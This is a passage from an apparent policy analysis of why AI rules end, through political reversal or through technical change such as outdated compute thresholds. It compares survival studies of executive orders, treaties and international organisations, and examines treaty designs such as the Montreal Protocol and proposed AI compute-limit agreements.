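The counts are small, but the difference is large. Technology overtook rules with a numerical threshold about as often as politics damaged instruments of every kind. Some rules were overtaken soon after they were adopted. Nvidia was selling a compliant chip about a month after the first American limits, and the first reasoning model appeared three months after the EU adopted its threshold.

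That model came out four months before Biden's order ended. If reasoning models damaged the EU's threshold, they also damaged the one in Biden's order, along with the draft reporting rule and the chip-export rule, which used the same number. The table lists only the most serious loss for each instrument, so it counts these three American instruments as political losses. Counting every loss would raise technology's total from three to six, against ten for politics.

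If the US election counts as one political event, the reasoning models should count as one technical event. Technology then goes back to three, for the reasoning models, the chips designed around American limits and the arrival of ChatGPT, while politics still has six. Declaring a tie at six each would be unfair because it would count the election once but the reasoning models more than once.

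## How long orders, treaties and international organisations last

The count of AI instruments covers 55 instrument-years and one change of party in the White House. Political scientists have followed other instruments for much longer, including US executive orders since 1937 and international organisations since 1815. Their work can be used to check whether AI instruments end unusually quickly and how often a change of government is the cause. It is less useful for studying technical change, which very few of them measured.

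### How survival analysis works

Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, also suits rules and organisations because many of them still exist when a study ends. If a treaty took effect in 2010 and was still in force when the study ended in 2012, it lasted at least two years, but its full lifespan is unknown. Leaving it out, or treating it as having ended after two years, would make treaties look shorter-lived than they are. Survival methods count it among the treaties that could have ended during those two years, then remove it without recording an end.

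The main quantity is the hazard, the rate at which instruments that have reached a given age then end. Several of the studies below use the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard at age t for a comparison group, such as one type of international agreement. The feature x is 1 for agreements of another type and 0 for the comparison group, and researchers estimate β from the data. The hazard ratio is e^β. If it is 0.5, agreements of the other type end at half the rate of the comparison group at every age. The rates per 100 instrument-years used for the AI cases are a cruder measure, because using them means assuming that the hazard is the same at every age.

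### Executive orders

About 75% of the nearly 6,500 executive orders that presidents signed between 1937 and January 2021 had never been revoked, according to *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024).

The two built on the work of the political scientist Sharece Thrower. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) applied survival analysis to orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She argued that an order's lifespan depends on the conditions in which a president signed it and on later politics. For example, a president facing a hostile Congress tends to write a more moderate order, which gives successors less reason to cancel it. Her results supported the theory. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she later attributed the longer lives of orders made during such conflicts to higher quality and wider consensus.

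These results are fragile. In the supplement to their article, Lowande and Poznansky report that 65 revocations in Thrower's data were credited to the wrong president because of mid-year handovers. After correcting the errors, they found that adding or removing control variables could make most of the political effects positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust. Part of the difficulty is that one order can cancel dozens of others, so revocations are not independent events. The four American cancellations of 2025 create the same problem in the count of AI instruments.

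Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked only whether a president revoked the order during the next full presidential term. This happened to about 11% of orders. The probability was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. That is a large increase on a base of 11%, but most orders still remained in force after a change of party.

Lowande and Poznansky also sorted orders by how hard their results are to undo. They counted an order as hard to undo if it released government property or information, physically moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a specific purpose. One such order set aside land in Nevada for target practice, and the bombing left the land good for little else. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders in this group and 30% of the rest. After controlling for political conditions, Lowande and Poznansky found a gap of 6.6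 percentage points for the next term alone.

Biden's AI order mainly told agencies to write guidance, propose rules and deliver reports, so most of it would probably fall into the group that is easier to reverse. Lowande and Poznansky put instructions like these in that group even if something lasting comes of them later. Such orders have become more common. Until the early 1950s, most executive orders directly affected government property or staff, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has. The 75% figure therefore describes a mix of orders that presidents no longer sign, and a modern order is probably more exposed to reversal.

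Revocation is also a poor measure of political conflict. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders at once, and the White House called them all "obsolete or inactive". That order accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data. Without it, the share of orders that presidents have revoked since 1937 would fall from about 25% to about 19%. Most of the cancelled orders had outlived their purpose long before, so the date of revocation gives little indication of when they stopped mattering.

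Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents from the signer's own party made most revocations, and that 29% of revoked orders were cancelled by the president who had signed them. Some of these orders may have become obsolete for technical reasons, but neither dataset records why a president cancelled an order.

Presidents can also amend an order instead of revoking it. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how Congress and public opinion limit presidents, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote the order.

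The same manuscript reports how many of their predecessors' orders new presidents revoked on taking office. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. In January 2025 Trump revoked 78 documents in a day, although these included memoranda as well as orders. Long-run averages may therefore understate the risk that an order signed now will be revoked.

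An order can also survive because people come to depend on it. *Persistent unilateral action*, a formal model of presidential policymaking, suggests that a sympathetic president can help a weak interest group by acting alone, and that the policy may then soften the opposition enough to last. Few groups had reason to defend Biden's reporting duty in the 15 months it existed, because companies bore the cost while the benefits were spread across the public.

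### Treaties and executive agreements

The United States makes binding international agreements in two main ways. A treaty, in the American sense, needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement rests on the president's own powers or on a law that Congress has passed by simple majority. The two are equally binding in international law.

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long US treaties and executive agreements last. His data cover 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, from the State Department's yearly list of agreements it considers in force. He counted an agreement as ended if it was missing from the next year's list. Only 5% were treaties. About 20% of all the agreements ended during the period, after an average of 7.3 years.

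Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements even after Nyarko controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the balance of parties in the Senate. For example, he estimated that a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years had a 50% chance of breaking down by the end of the period if it was an executive agreement, and a 15% chance if it was a treaty.

The first figure is probably too high. Nyarko also gives a second pair of figures, 40% and 14%, and the two pairs fit together if the first is the cumulative hazard. This is the sum of the yearly risks, which is not itself a probability. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H):

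1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.39

1 − e^(−0.15) = 0.14

On this reading, the executive agreement had about a 40% chance of ending, which is still nearly three times the treaty's.

Nyarko's explanation is that a treaty signals commitment, because a president who goes to the trouble of winning two-thirds of the Senate probably means to keep the promise. If so, treaties should have the greatest advantage when the president has little support in the Senate. The data weakly support this, with a hazard ratio of about 0.27 for agreements made when support was low and 0.31 when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, because no president in the period could reach two-thirds without votes from the other party.

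Barbara Koremenos (2019) objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that duration does not measure commitment, since states intend many agreements to end, and that Nyarko did not control for intended duration. In the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas for a limited time. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent deal would probably have been impossible, but a temporary one let them renegotiate, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Cooperation on coffee lasted about 25 years through a series of short agreements, but Nyarko would count each expiry as a failure.

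Koremenos's dataset contains 234 agreements chosen at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. In the 76 that include the United States, executive agreements were more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have an end date. Short terms may therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty, which would matter for AI. She adds that a permanent treaty can last because it requires little. She argues that the coffee agreements required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

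Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs?* adds that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The other country may have withdrawn, or both may have replaced the agreement with a better one. The list can also include agreements that everyone has stopped using, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts". He also doubts that foreign governments usually press for the treaty form. In the second round of US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons, for example, it was the Senate that insisted on a treaty. Senators may insist on treaties for the agreements they expect to matter longest, in which case the treaty form would not itself be the reason those agreements last.

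Nyarko's results still make it unlikely that treaties end faster than other agreements. But his data include only agreements that took effect, so they would have excluded the Council of Europe's AI convention, which was still waiting for ratifications in mid-June 2026.

### International organisations

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. All 561 had at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years of their founding.

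Cooperation sometimes continued after an organisation ended. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed into others. Members dissolved 58 and let 48 fade away, which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni defines as more than ten years without activity. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

War and upheaval explain much of when international organisations end. About 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, against 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Organisations with members around the world were much more likely to survive than regional ones. Technical and scientific bodies ended at a rate about 40% lower than economic ones. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, has operated since 1865.

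A second article by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), compares periods of crisis and calm. Between 1939 and 1949, 38% of non-technical organisations ended, compared with 16% of technical ones. In the same period, 55% of organisations less than ten years old ended, compared with 27% of all organisations. During the Great Depression, however, technical organisations ended slightly more often than the others, possibly because their funding ran out.

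Organisations that deal with technical subjects can still face political conflict. The International Copyright Organization had 14 members on four continents and worked in a period without major shifts in power, so statistically its chances of survival were good. It ended in 1971, after developing countries had spent years contesting copyright rules that favoured exporters of books and other works. AI could divide countries in the same way, because a few of them make most of the advanced models.

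Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that technical bodies may be more exposed to technological shocks that make their services obsolete, but she did not test this directly. The shocks she measured were wars, the Depression, the end of empires and the end of the Cold War. The telecommunications bodies offer some evidence. At least four newer bodies, for telegraphy, long-distance telephone calls and radio, closed between 1932 and 1963, and the Telecommunication Union eventually took over their work. The Union began as the International Telegraph Union and changed its name in the 1930s as its work widened. Cooperation in this field survived technical change, which favoured the body that could take on new subjects.

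Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a random sample of 150 organisations and separated outright death from replacement and from absorption into another body. Secretariat size was the only significant predictor of death, and organisations with larger staffs were more likely to survive. Wars between members, economic crises and domestic politics had no significant effect. Organisations were more likely to be replaced if their members wanted different things or if their institutions were weak.

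The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni mostly measured global or regional shocks, which explain why many organisations end in the same decade, while a large staff may explain which ones survive. Debre and Dijkstra accept that powerful states might give large staffs to the organisations they already intend to keep. Either way, the international network of AI institutes looks vulnerable, since it relies on its members for staff.

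Debre and Dijkstra also found that flexibility clauses, such as rules for amending a treaty or withdrawing from it, had no effect on survival. They call this surprising, because negotiators include these clauses to help organisations cope with shocks. But survival is a limited test of these clauses, because an organisation can last for decades with outdated rules. A flexibility clause might have kept the rules useful without changing the organisation's lifespan.

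Sorting organisations into living and dead can miss those that exist in name but do very little, which the political scientist Julia Gray called zombies in her study of economic organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites her example of the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed in 2012. Gray found that the most active organisations had capable staff with freedom to act on their own. Her category would probably suit some AI bodies better than a count of closures, because a testing institute can stay open after losing its influence.

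*Political Learning from Rare Events*, a study of US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, estimates that an agency's risk of termination is highest about five years after its creation. The explanation is that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs. Britain's AI institute and the American AI testing centre both date from November 2023, so they would reach that age in late 2028.

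### Why US–Russian arms control agreements ended

Arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison for international AI rules, because they limited a dangerous technology that kept improving. Several have ended since 2002. Changes of government, worsening relations and new missile technology all contributed, to different degrees.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. By then American engineers thought that a limited national defence might be feasible, and North Korea had tested a long-range rocket in 1998. Bill Clinton had already sought changes to the treaty, which Russia resisted. Technical change therefore created pressure to revise the treaty under presidents of both parties, but Bush's election is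 probably why the United States withdrew instead of continuing to negotiate. Relations with Russia were fairly good at the time, and the two countries signed another arms agreement in May 2002.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2019. The treaty's definitions had not gone out of date, since they already covered the missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building many such missiles. Distrust between the powers was the main cause of the withdrawal, but the change of president affected the timing, since Obama had stayed in the treaty despite making the same accusation.

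New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force in 2011. The 2020 US election helped prolong it, because Joe Biden agreed an extension with Russia in his first two weeks as president, just before the treaty would have expired. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its limits did not cover some new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. This gap was a reason to want a broader successor, but Russia would almost certainly have suspended its participation even if those weapons had not existed.

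Judged by the two questions used for the AI cases, technology was a necessary cause in the case of the missile defence treaty but probably not in the other two, where relations between the powers mattered most. Counting only elections would miss this cause, since relations can collapse while the same leaders stay in office. An AI agreement that depended on the United States and China would run a similar risk.

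### Laws that technology overtook

Technical change has overtaken some older laws that nobody repealed. Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act in 1984 to stop companies from copying the layout of a rival's chip. They could photograph a chip's layers and reproduce them far more cheaply than the original company had designed them. The act gave chip layouts their own form of protection for ten years.

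Chips soon became too complex to copy this way, and their designs became closely tied to the factories that made them. Courts have decided only a handful of cases under the act, which is still in force. Other countries adopted similar laws. A 1989 treaty on the subject never took effect, but the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property absorbed most of its content, which spread the protection around the world while it was becoming less useful.

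The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became outdated because its definitions did not cover general-purpose computers. Congress wrote it with digital tape recorders in mind, requiring manufacturers to limit repeated copying and pay royalties on recorders and blank media. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player that copied music from a computer's hard drive. Less than seven years after it passed, the act did not cover the way most people would come to copy music, but it remains in force.

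Survival analysis would count both laws as successes because neither has ended. It would also count a compute threshold that stays in a statute after it no longer identifies the most capable models. Long survival therefore cannot show that technology rarely makes rules obsolete.

### What the longer records imply for AI

The studies measure different things, so the table converts their results to yearly rates for a rough comparison with the AI count. The rates for treaties and executive agreements are Nyarko's cumulative hazards divided by 30 years. The rate for all agreements is the number that ended, about 1,590, divided by the 129,518 yearly observations in his data. The rate for executive orders is the 11% that presidents revoked, divided by the four years of a presidential term.

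| Instruments | Period | Ends per 100 instrument-years |
|---|---|---|
| US treaties (typical case) | 1982–2012 | 0.5 |
| US executive agreements (typical case) | 1982–2012 | 1.7 |
| All US international agreements | 1982–2012 | 1.2 |
| International organisations | By decade since 1910 | 0.5 to 2.9 |
| US executive orders, in the next full term | 1937–2020 | About 3 |
| Adopted AI instruments | 2022–2026 | 6.5, or 2.2 if the 2024 US election counts once |

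AI instruments seem to have ended about two to thirteen times as fast as the others, but this estimate rests on three cancellations by one administration. Even if the three were independent, the 95% range would be about 1.3 to 19 per 100 instrument-years, which overlaps with the rates in most of the older records. Counting them as one event gives a rate close to that for executive orders. AI instruments are also young, and young organisations and agencies tend to be at greater risk of ending. The evidence so far does not show that governments abandon AI rules unusually quickly.

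The results on executive orders probably apply to AI almost directly, because a president has the same power over an AI order as over any other. They suggest that orders are at greater risk after a change of party and last longer when their results are hard to undo. Findings about international organisations are harder to apply to AI, because most of the bodies studied began before the internet, and many of those that ended did so during wars or other upheavals larger than any AI bodies have faced so far.

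Technical change is the hardest part to transfer. Among Nyarko's agreements that ended, the average lifespan was 7.3 years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase about 126,000-fold in that time:

5^7.3 ≈ 126,000

Growth of 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to recent growth in sales of AI computing power, would produce an increase of about 800-fold. A fixed compute threshold would be badly out of date in either case, even in an agreement that lasted no longer than average. Conditions rarely change that much during trade and postal agreements. The Telecommunication Union outlasted the telegraph, but its members had decades to adjust to the telephone and radio.

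## Designing international AI rules to survive both kinds of change

International AI agreements need some provisions that stop governments from abandoning them and others that keep their contents current. Arms control and environmental law offer tested examples of both, but some of these provisions interfere with each other.

### Provisions against political reversal

Ratification gives a treaty some protection at home. Legislators who approve a treaty often pass laws to carry it out, and a new leader can't repeal those laws alone. The US Congress, for example, amended the Clean Air Act to enforce the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Ratification does less to keep a country in the treaty. George W. Bush and Donald Trump each took the United States out of an arms control treaty without a Senate vote. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving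 NATO in this way.

A long notice period can outlast the government that wants to leave a treaty. The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect in November 2016. Countries could not give notice to leave for the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the earliest possible date was 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden brought the country back in 107 days later. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year restriction had expired, so he could leave again with only a year's notice. Most conventions of the International Labour Organization avoid this problem by allowing withdrawal only during one year in every ten.

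Many arms control treaties also require a departing state to name "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The state judges for itself whether such events have occurred, so the condition mainly forces it to explain its decision in public.

A treaty can continue after one member leaves. The Paris Agreement has continued without the United States, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, expired for every member two years after Japan gave notice in December 1934. The benefit of continuing depends on the harm the treaty addresses. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that the remaining members avoid emitting still helps, but a cap on dangerous AI training achieves little if the country with the most advanced companies is outside it. Shared testing methods and incident reports would keep more of their value without that country.

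An international body also needs staff and money that a single government can't suddenly withdraw. It can hire its own officials on fixed terms instead of borrowing them from members, and it can keep a reserve. If a member that pays 40% of the budget leaves, a reserve equal to one year's spending covers the gap for 2.5 years (1 ÷ 0.4), which gives the remaining members time to find the money or wait for an election.

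Governments can also spread the work over several countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a network of national AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. If one government redirected its institute, the others could keep auditing. But the network would still depend on Washington for access to American models, as Britain's institute does.

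### Provisions against technical change

Technical annexes, a common kind of adaptation clause, hold the numbers, lists and test methods that drafters expect to change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to an annex can take effect if no member objects within 90 days. Otherwise, all the members decide. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the members added the Novichok family of poisons to the convention's list. The change took effect 27 months after the attack, which is quick for a treaty but slow compared with the pace of change in AI.

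Members can also delegate updates to an expert body that works between their meetings, but that body needs to know when to act. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared how four AI frameworks, including Biden's order and the EU's AI Act, can be updated, and found that none specifies what information should prompt a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. Still, the European Commission's long delay over its compute threshold suggests that it would help to specify when an update is due. A treaty could oblige the expert body to propose a new threshold whenever several models below the existing one match the abilities of models above it.

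Review conferences bring all of a treaty's members together at fixed intervals. Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years and have never amended it. Scholefield and colleagues found much shorter intervals in proposals for AI, from a yearly meeting in Geneva to revisions every couple of months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed compute limit would become 3 times looser between yearly reviews and 243 times looser between five-yearly ones.

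An expiry date forces a treaty's members to decide whether to renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Drafters can also replace a number with a purpose, such as preventing AI that humans can't control, but then somebody has to decide which systems the rule covers. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test. Their treaty therefore presumes that anyone who breaks its numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so enforcing the purpose still depends on a number.

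### Easy to update, easy to gut

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and lets a committee change that limit by simple majority. The committee could update the limit as technology changes, but it could also raise it to 10^30, which would exempt every existing model while leaving the ban in place on paper. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats a large enough increase as equivalent to ending the agreement. A hostile government might well win a vote to raise the limit even if it couldn't win a vote to repeal the treaty.

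Drafters could make the limit easy to tighten and hard to loosen. That protects against sabotage, but it also makes an overly strict limit hard to correct, and regulators sometimes need to relax a threshold, as the EU's case shows.

Another option is to fix a range in the main text and let the committee move the number only within it. If the range allows a tenfold reduction and the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the committee will reach the bottom of the range in ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years. A wider range would last longer but would give a hostile committee more room. Who votes, and by what majority, matters as much as the range.

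### The Montreal Protocol's fixed core and adjustable limits

The usual way to help international rules survive both political and technical change is to combine a fixed core with an adjustable annex. The main text sets out the duty, its purpose and the terms for leaving, and members can change it only through ratification. The annex contains the numerical limits, which members can change through a faster procedure. The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example, although its limits are in the articles rather than an annex.

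Its first version was modest. Developed countries had to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a history from the US Environmental Protection Agency. But the negotiators had included a way to change the limits without a new treaty. The current procedure, in article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), works as follows:

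1. Expert panels assess the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by two-thirds of those voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
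4. The change binds every party six months after official notice. Nobody has to ratify it, and nobody can opt out.

The double majority replaced an earlier rule that the two-thirds of parties backing a change had to represent at least half of all consumption, according to the amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The old rule let a few large consumers block a change. Under a two-thirds vote alone, developing countries, which make up about three-quarters of the parties, could have outvoted the rich countries on their own.

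An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can be very small. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in December 1995 the parties replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula that caps HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced CFCs. The change became binding on all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

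Other adjustments were drastic. In 1990 the parties moved from halving CFCs to ending their use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The parties appear to have reached consensus every time, so the voting rule has probably worked mainly by giving objectors a reason to bargain. Funding helped too, and when the parties sped up the end of HCFCs in 2007, they promised developing countries stable funding for the costs. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* credits that deal largely to the treaty's history of continuous adjustment.

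The procedure can also loosen limits. In 2018 the parties let developed countries keep small amounts of HCFCs for a few specialised uses, such as servicing fire-fighting equipment. No party has used the procedure to severely weaken the treaty, and none has left. Leaving would be costly, because members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members.

Adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, when Barack Obama was president, the parties agreed to cut HFCs, which had replaced HCFCs and don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The United States ratified that amendment six years later, under Joe Biden. Governments could change the limit on a listed chemical within months, but ratification of an amendment adding a new one could depend on the outcome of an election.

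An AI treaty modelled on the protocol would have the same weakness. The parties could quickly change a limit on training compute from 10^25 to 10^24 operations. Replacing training compute with another measure would be slower, like adding a new chemical to the protocol, and AI developers find new sources of capability much more often than industry invents a new class of refrigerant.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

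Two recent proposals show how researchers have tried to apply these ideas to AI.

| | Montreal Protocol | Scher and colleagues' draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | No end date | Five years, then two more or termination |
| Notice before leaving | One year, after at least four years under its limits | 12 months | Four months |
| Changing a limit | Vote with a double majority, binding after six months | At once for 30 days if urgent, then only with US and Chinese consent | Parties agree on conditions for raising it |
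| Changing what the rule measures | Amendment that each party must ratify | Amendment by US and Chinese consent | No procedure |
| Scheduled review | Expert assessment at least every four years | Conference every three years | At the end of the five years |

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction risks from AI, published their draft. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than a twentieth of the estimated compute for GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

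Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would test models trained within the limits and propose changes. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but after 30 days the change would need the Council's approval. The Council could also amend the treaty itself, while other members could only make recommendations.

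If a new American government wanted to leave the agreement legally, it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, which would mean giving up most of its AI industry. Other members could still respond to an American attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force, but that threat is not very credible against a nuclear power.

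The new government would do better to stay and obstruct than to leave. Because the Council needs consensus, either member could block the budget, the appointment of a director-general or an inspection of a suspected site, including one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is better protected against blocked inspections, because an inspection that one member demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

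If the United States did leave, China would be the only Council member and, on the draft's wording, could amend the treaty alone. Until it did so, nobody could lawfully start a run above 10^22 operations, because each one needs approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Scher and colleagues allow for a larger Council, which would cope better with a departure, although each new member would add another veto. They also mention stronger measures they left out, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

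If both governments stay but training compute stops predicting capability, the technical body would probably notice, because it tests new models, and the director-general could lower the thresholds the same day. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better algorithms, to slow the fall in the computing needed for a given ability. Without that restriction, if the computing needed fell threefold a year, a run of 10^22 operations would match what 10^24 achieved at signing after ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years, and nobody would be monitoring it.

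Lower thresholds would not help if new abilities came from running existing models for longer or prompting them better. The draft leaves existing models in use, and its list of restricted methods excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters. Extending the treaty to these techniques would probably require an amendment. Two governments could agree on an amendment faster than 190 could, but either would have a reason to refuse if it was gaining from the new methods.

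### A limit with an end date

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke starts from a similar cap on training compute and considers when governments should relax it. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, and that no signatory can physically stop another from breaking the agreement. He then grades possible conditions for raising the cap on four criteria: accuracy (whether they track the real risk), verifiability, respect for national sovereignty, and precedent.

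No condition for lifting the limits does well on every criterion. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer, and companies could spend the final year preparing to expand. A period without AI accidents is also easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness rates best for accuracy, but experts don't agree on how to measure it.

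Finke therefore recommends imposing limits on AI at once and postponing only the conditions for relaxing them. The precedent is the ozone layer, which governments also addressed in stages. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed them mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would not delay the limits themselves because AI is developing faster. A new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them within five years. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

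A new government could leave quickly under this design. Finke chose four months' notice because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about that long, and signatories would need time to respond if an outsider caught up. A president who gave notice on taking office on 20 January could therefore leave by 20 May. The notice period is shorter than about 70% of those in a sample of 86 international agreements. A government willing to wait could get out without giving notice by refusing to agree to the next phase in the fifth year. Any five-year period also includes a US presidential election. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase, which would stop a minor member from blocking it but probably not the United States or China.

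If the technical shock came in the second year and training compute stopped predicting capability, the cap would restrict companies without reducing much risk. Finke proposes no procedure for tightening or replacing it before the fifth year. The end date would still prevent the obsolete cap from lasting for decades, and the organisation could base its conditions on safety research instead of compute. Finke mentions limits on capabilities as an alternative but considers them harder to define and verify.

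A government might also cite the technical change as a legal reason to leave an agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. Negotiators in 2026 could hardly claim they did not foresee that compute might become a poor measure, since Scher and colleagues discuss the possibility in the notes to their draft.

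### Should AI rules be hard to change?

Durable rules can preserve early mistakes. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators tend to panic about new technology and write narrow rules that entrench large companies and soon go out of date. He would instead let courts apply general law, such as the rules on fraud and compensation for harm, case by case. That approach works less well between countries, because no international court can hear most claims against an AI company, and compensation comes only after the harm.

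Kolt and colleagues argue that where harm spreads quickly, governments that wait for evidence may act too late, like a country that closes its borders after a disease has spread. Their argument resembles the control horn of Collingridge's dilemma. Acting early means accepting some mistakes, which favours rules whose numbers can be adjusted.

Elected governments also have a claim to change course. A voter who opposes an AI treaty may reasonably object that a previous government signed away the choice. Long notice periods partly answer this objection because they delay a change without forbidding it. Delegation is harder to defend because it can bind voters in a member state to a number that no one they elected approved. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that some later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties, on exemptions for a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce.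 The court was partly concerned that Congress would otherwise have handed lawmaking power to an international body.

Detailed procedures may help a hostile successor. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that adopts AI for administrative decisions and sets up standard checks to keep them lawful. With some probability, the next leader wants to abuse the system. Clear checks make open violations easy to catch, but they also let insiders learn what passes and revise a submission until it does. Once the checks deter blatant abuse, standardising them further can therefore increase the total risk.

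Peterson's model is about national agencies, but an AI treaty could have a similar problem. A government that stayed in Scher and colleagues' treaty could study the list of approved training techniques and design a forbidden project to resemble a permitted one. The treaty's requirement for both American and Chinese approval partly defends against this, because a new government in one country would control only one of the inspectors.

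### Can any clause hold a great power?

No provision can force the United States or China to stay in a treaty. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, argues that institutional design can't be separated from the distribution of power, and that major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis. It adds that a few companies make many of the important decisions.

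Drafters can still influence what a country loses by leaving and what remains afterwards. Members of the Montreal Protocol keep access to trade in the chemicals it controls, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would similarly deny AI chips to countries outside it. Losing access would put real pressure on most governments, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. For a great power, the best protection is probably that people at home have come to depend on the policy, which also helps some executive orders last.

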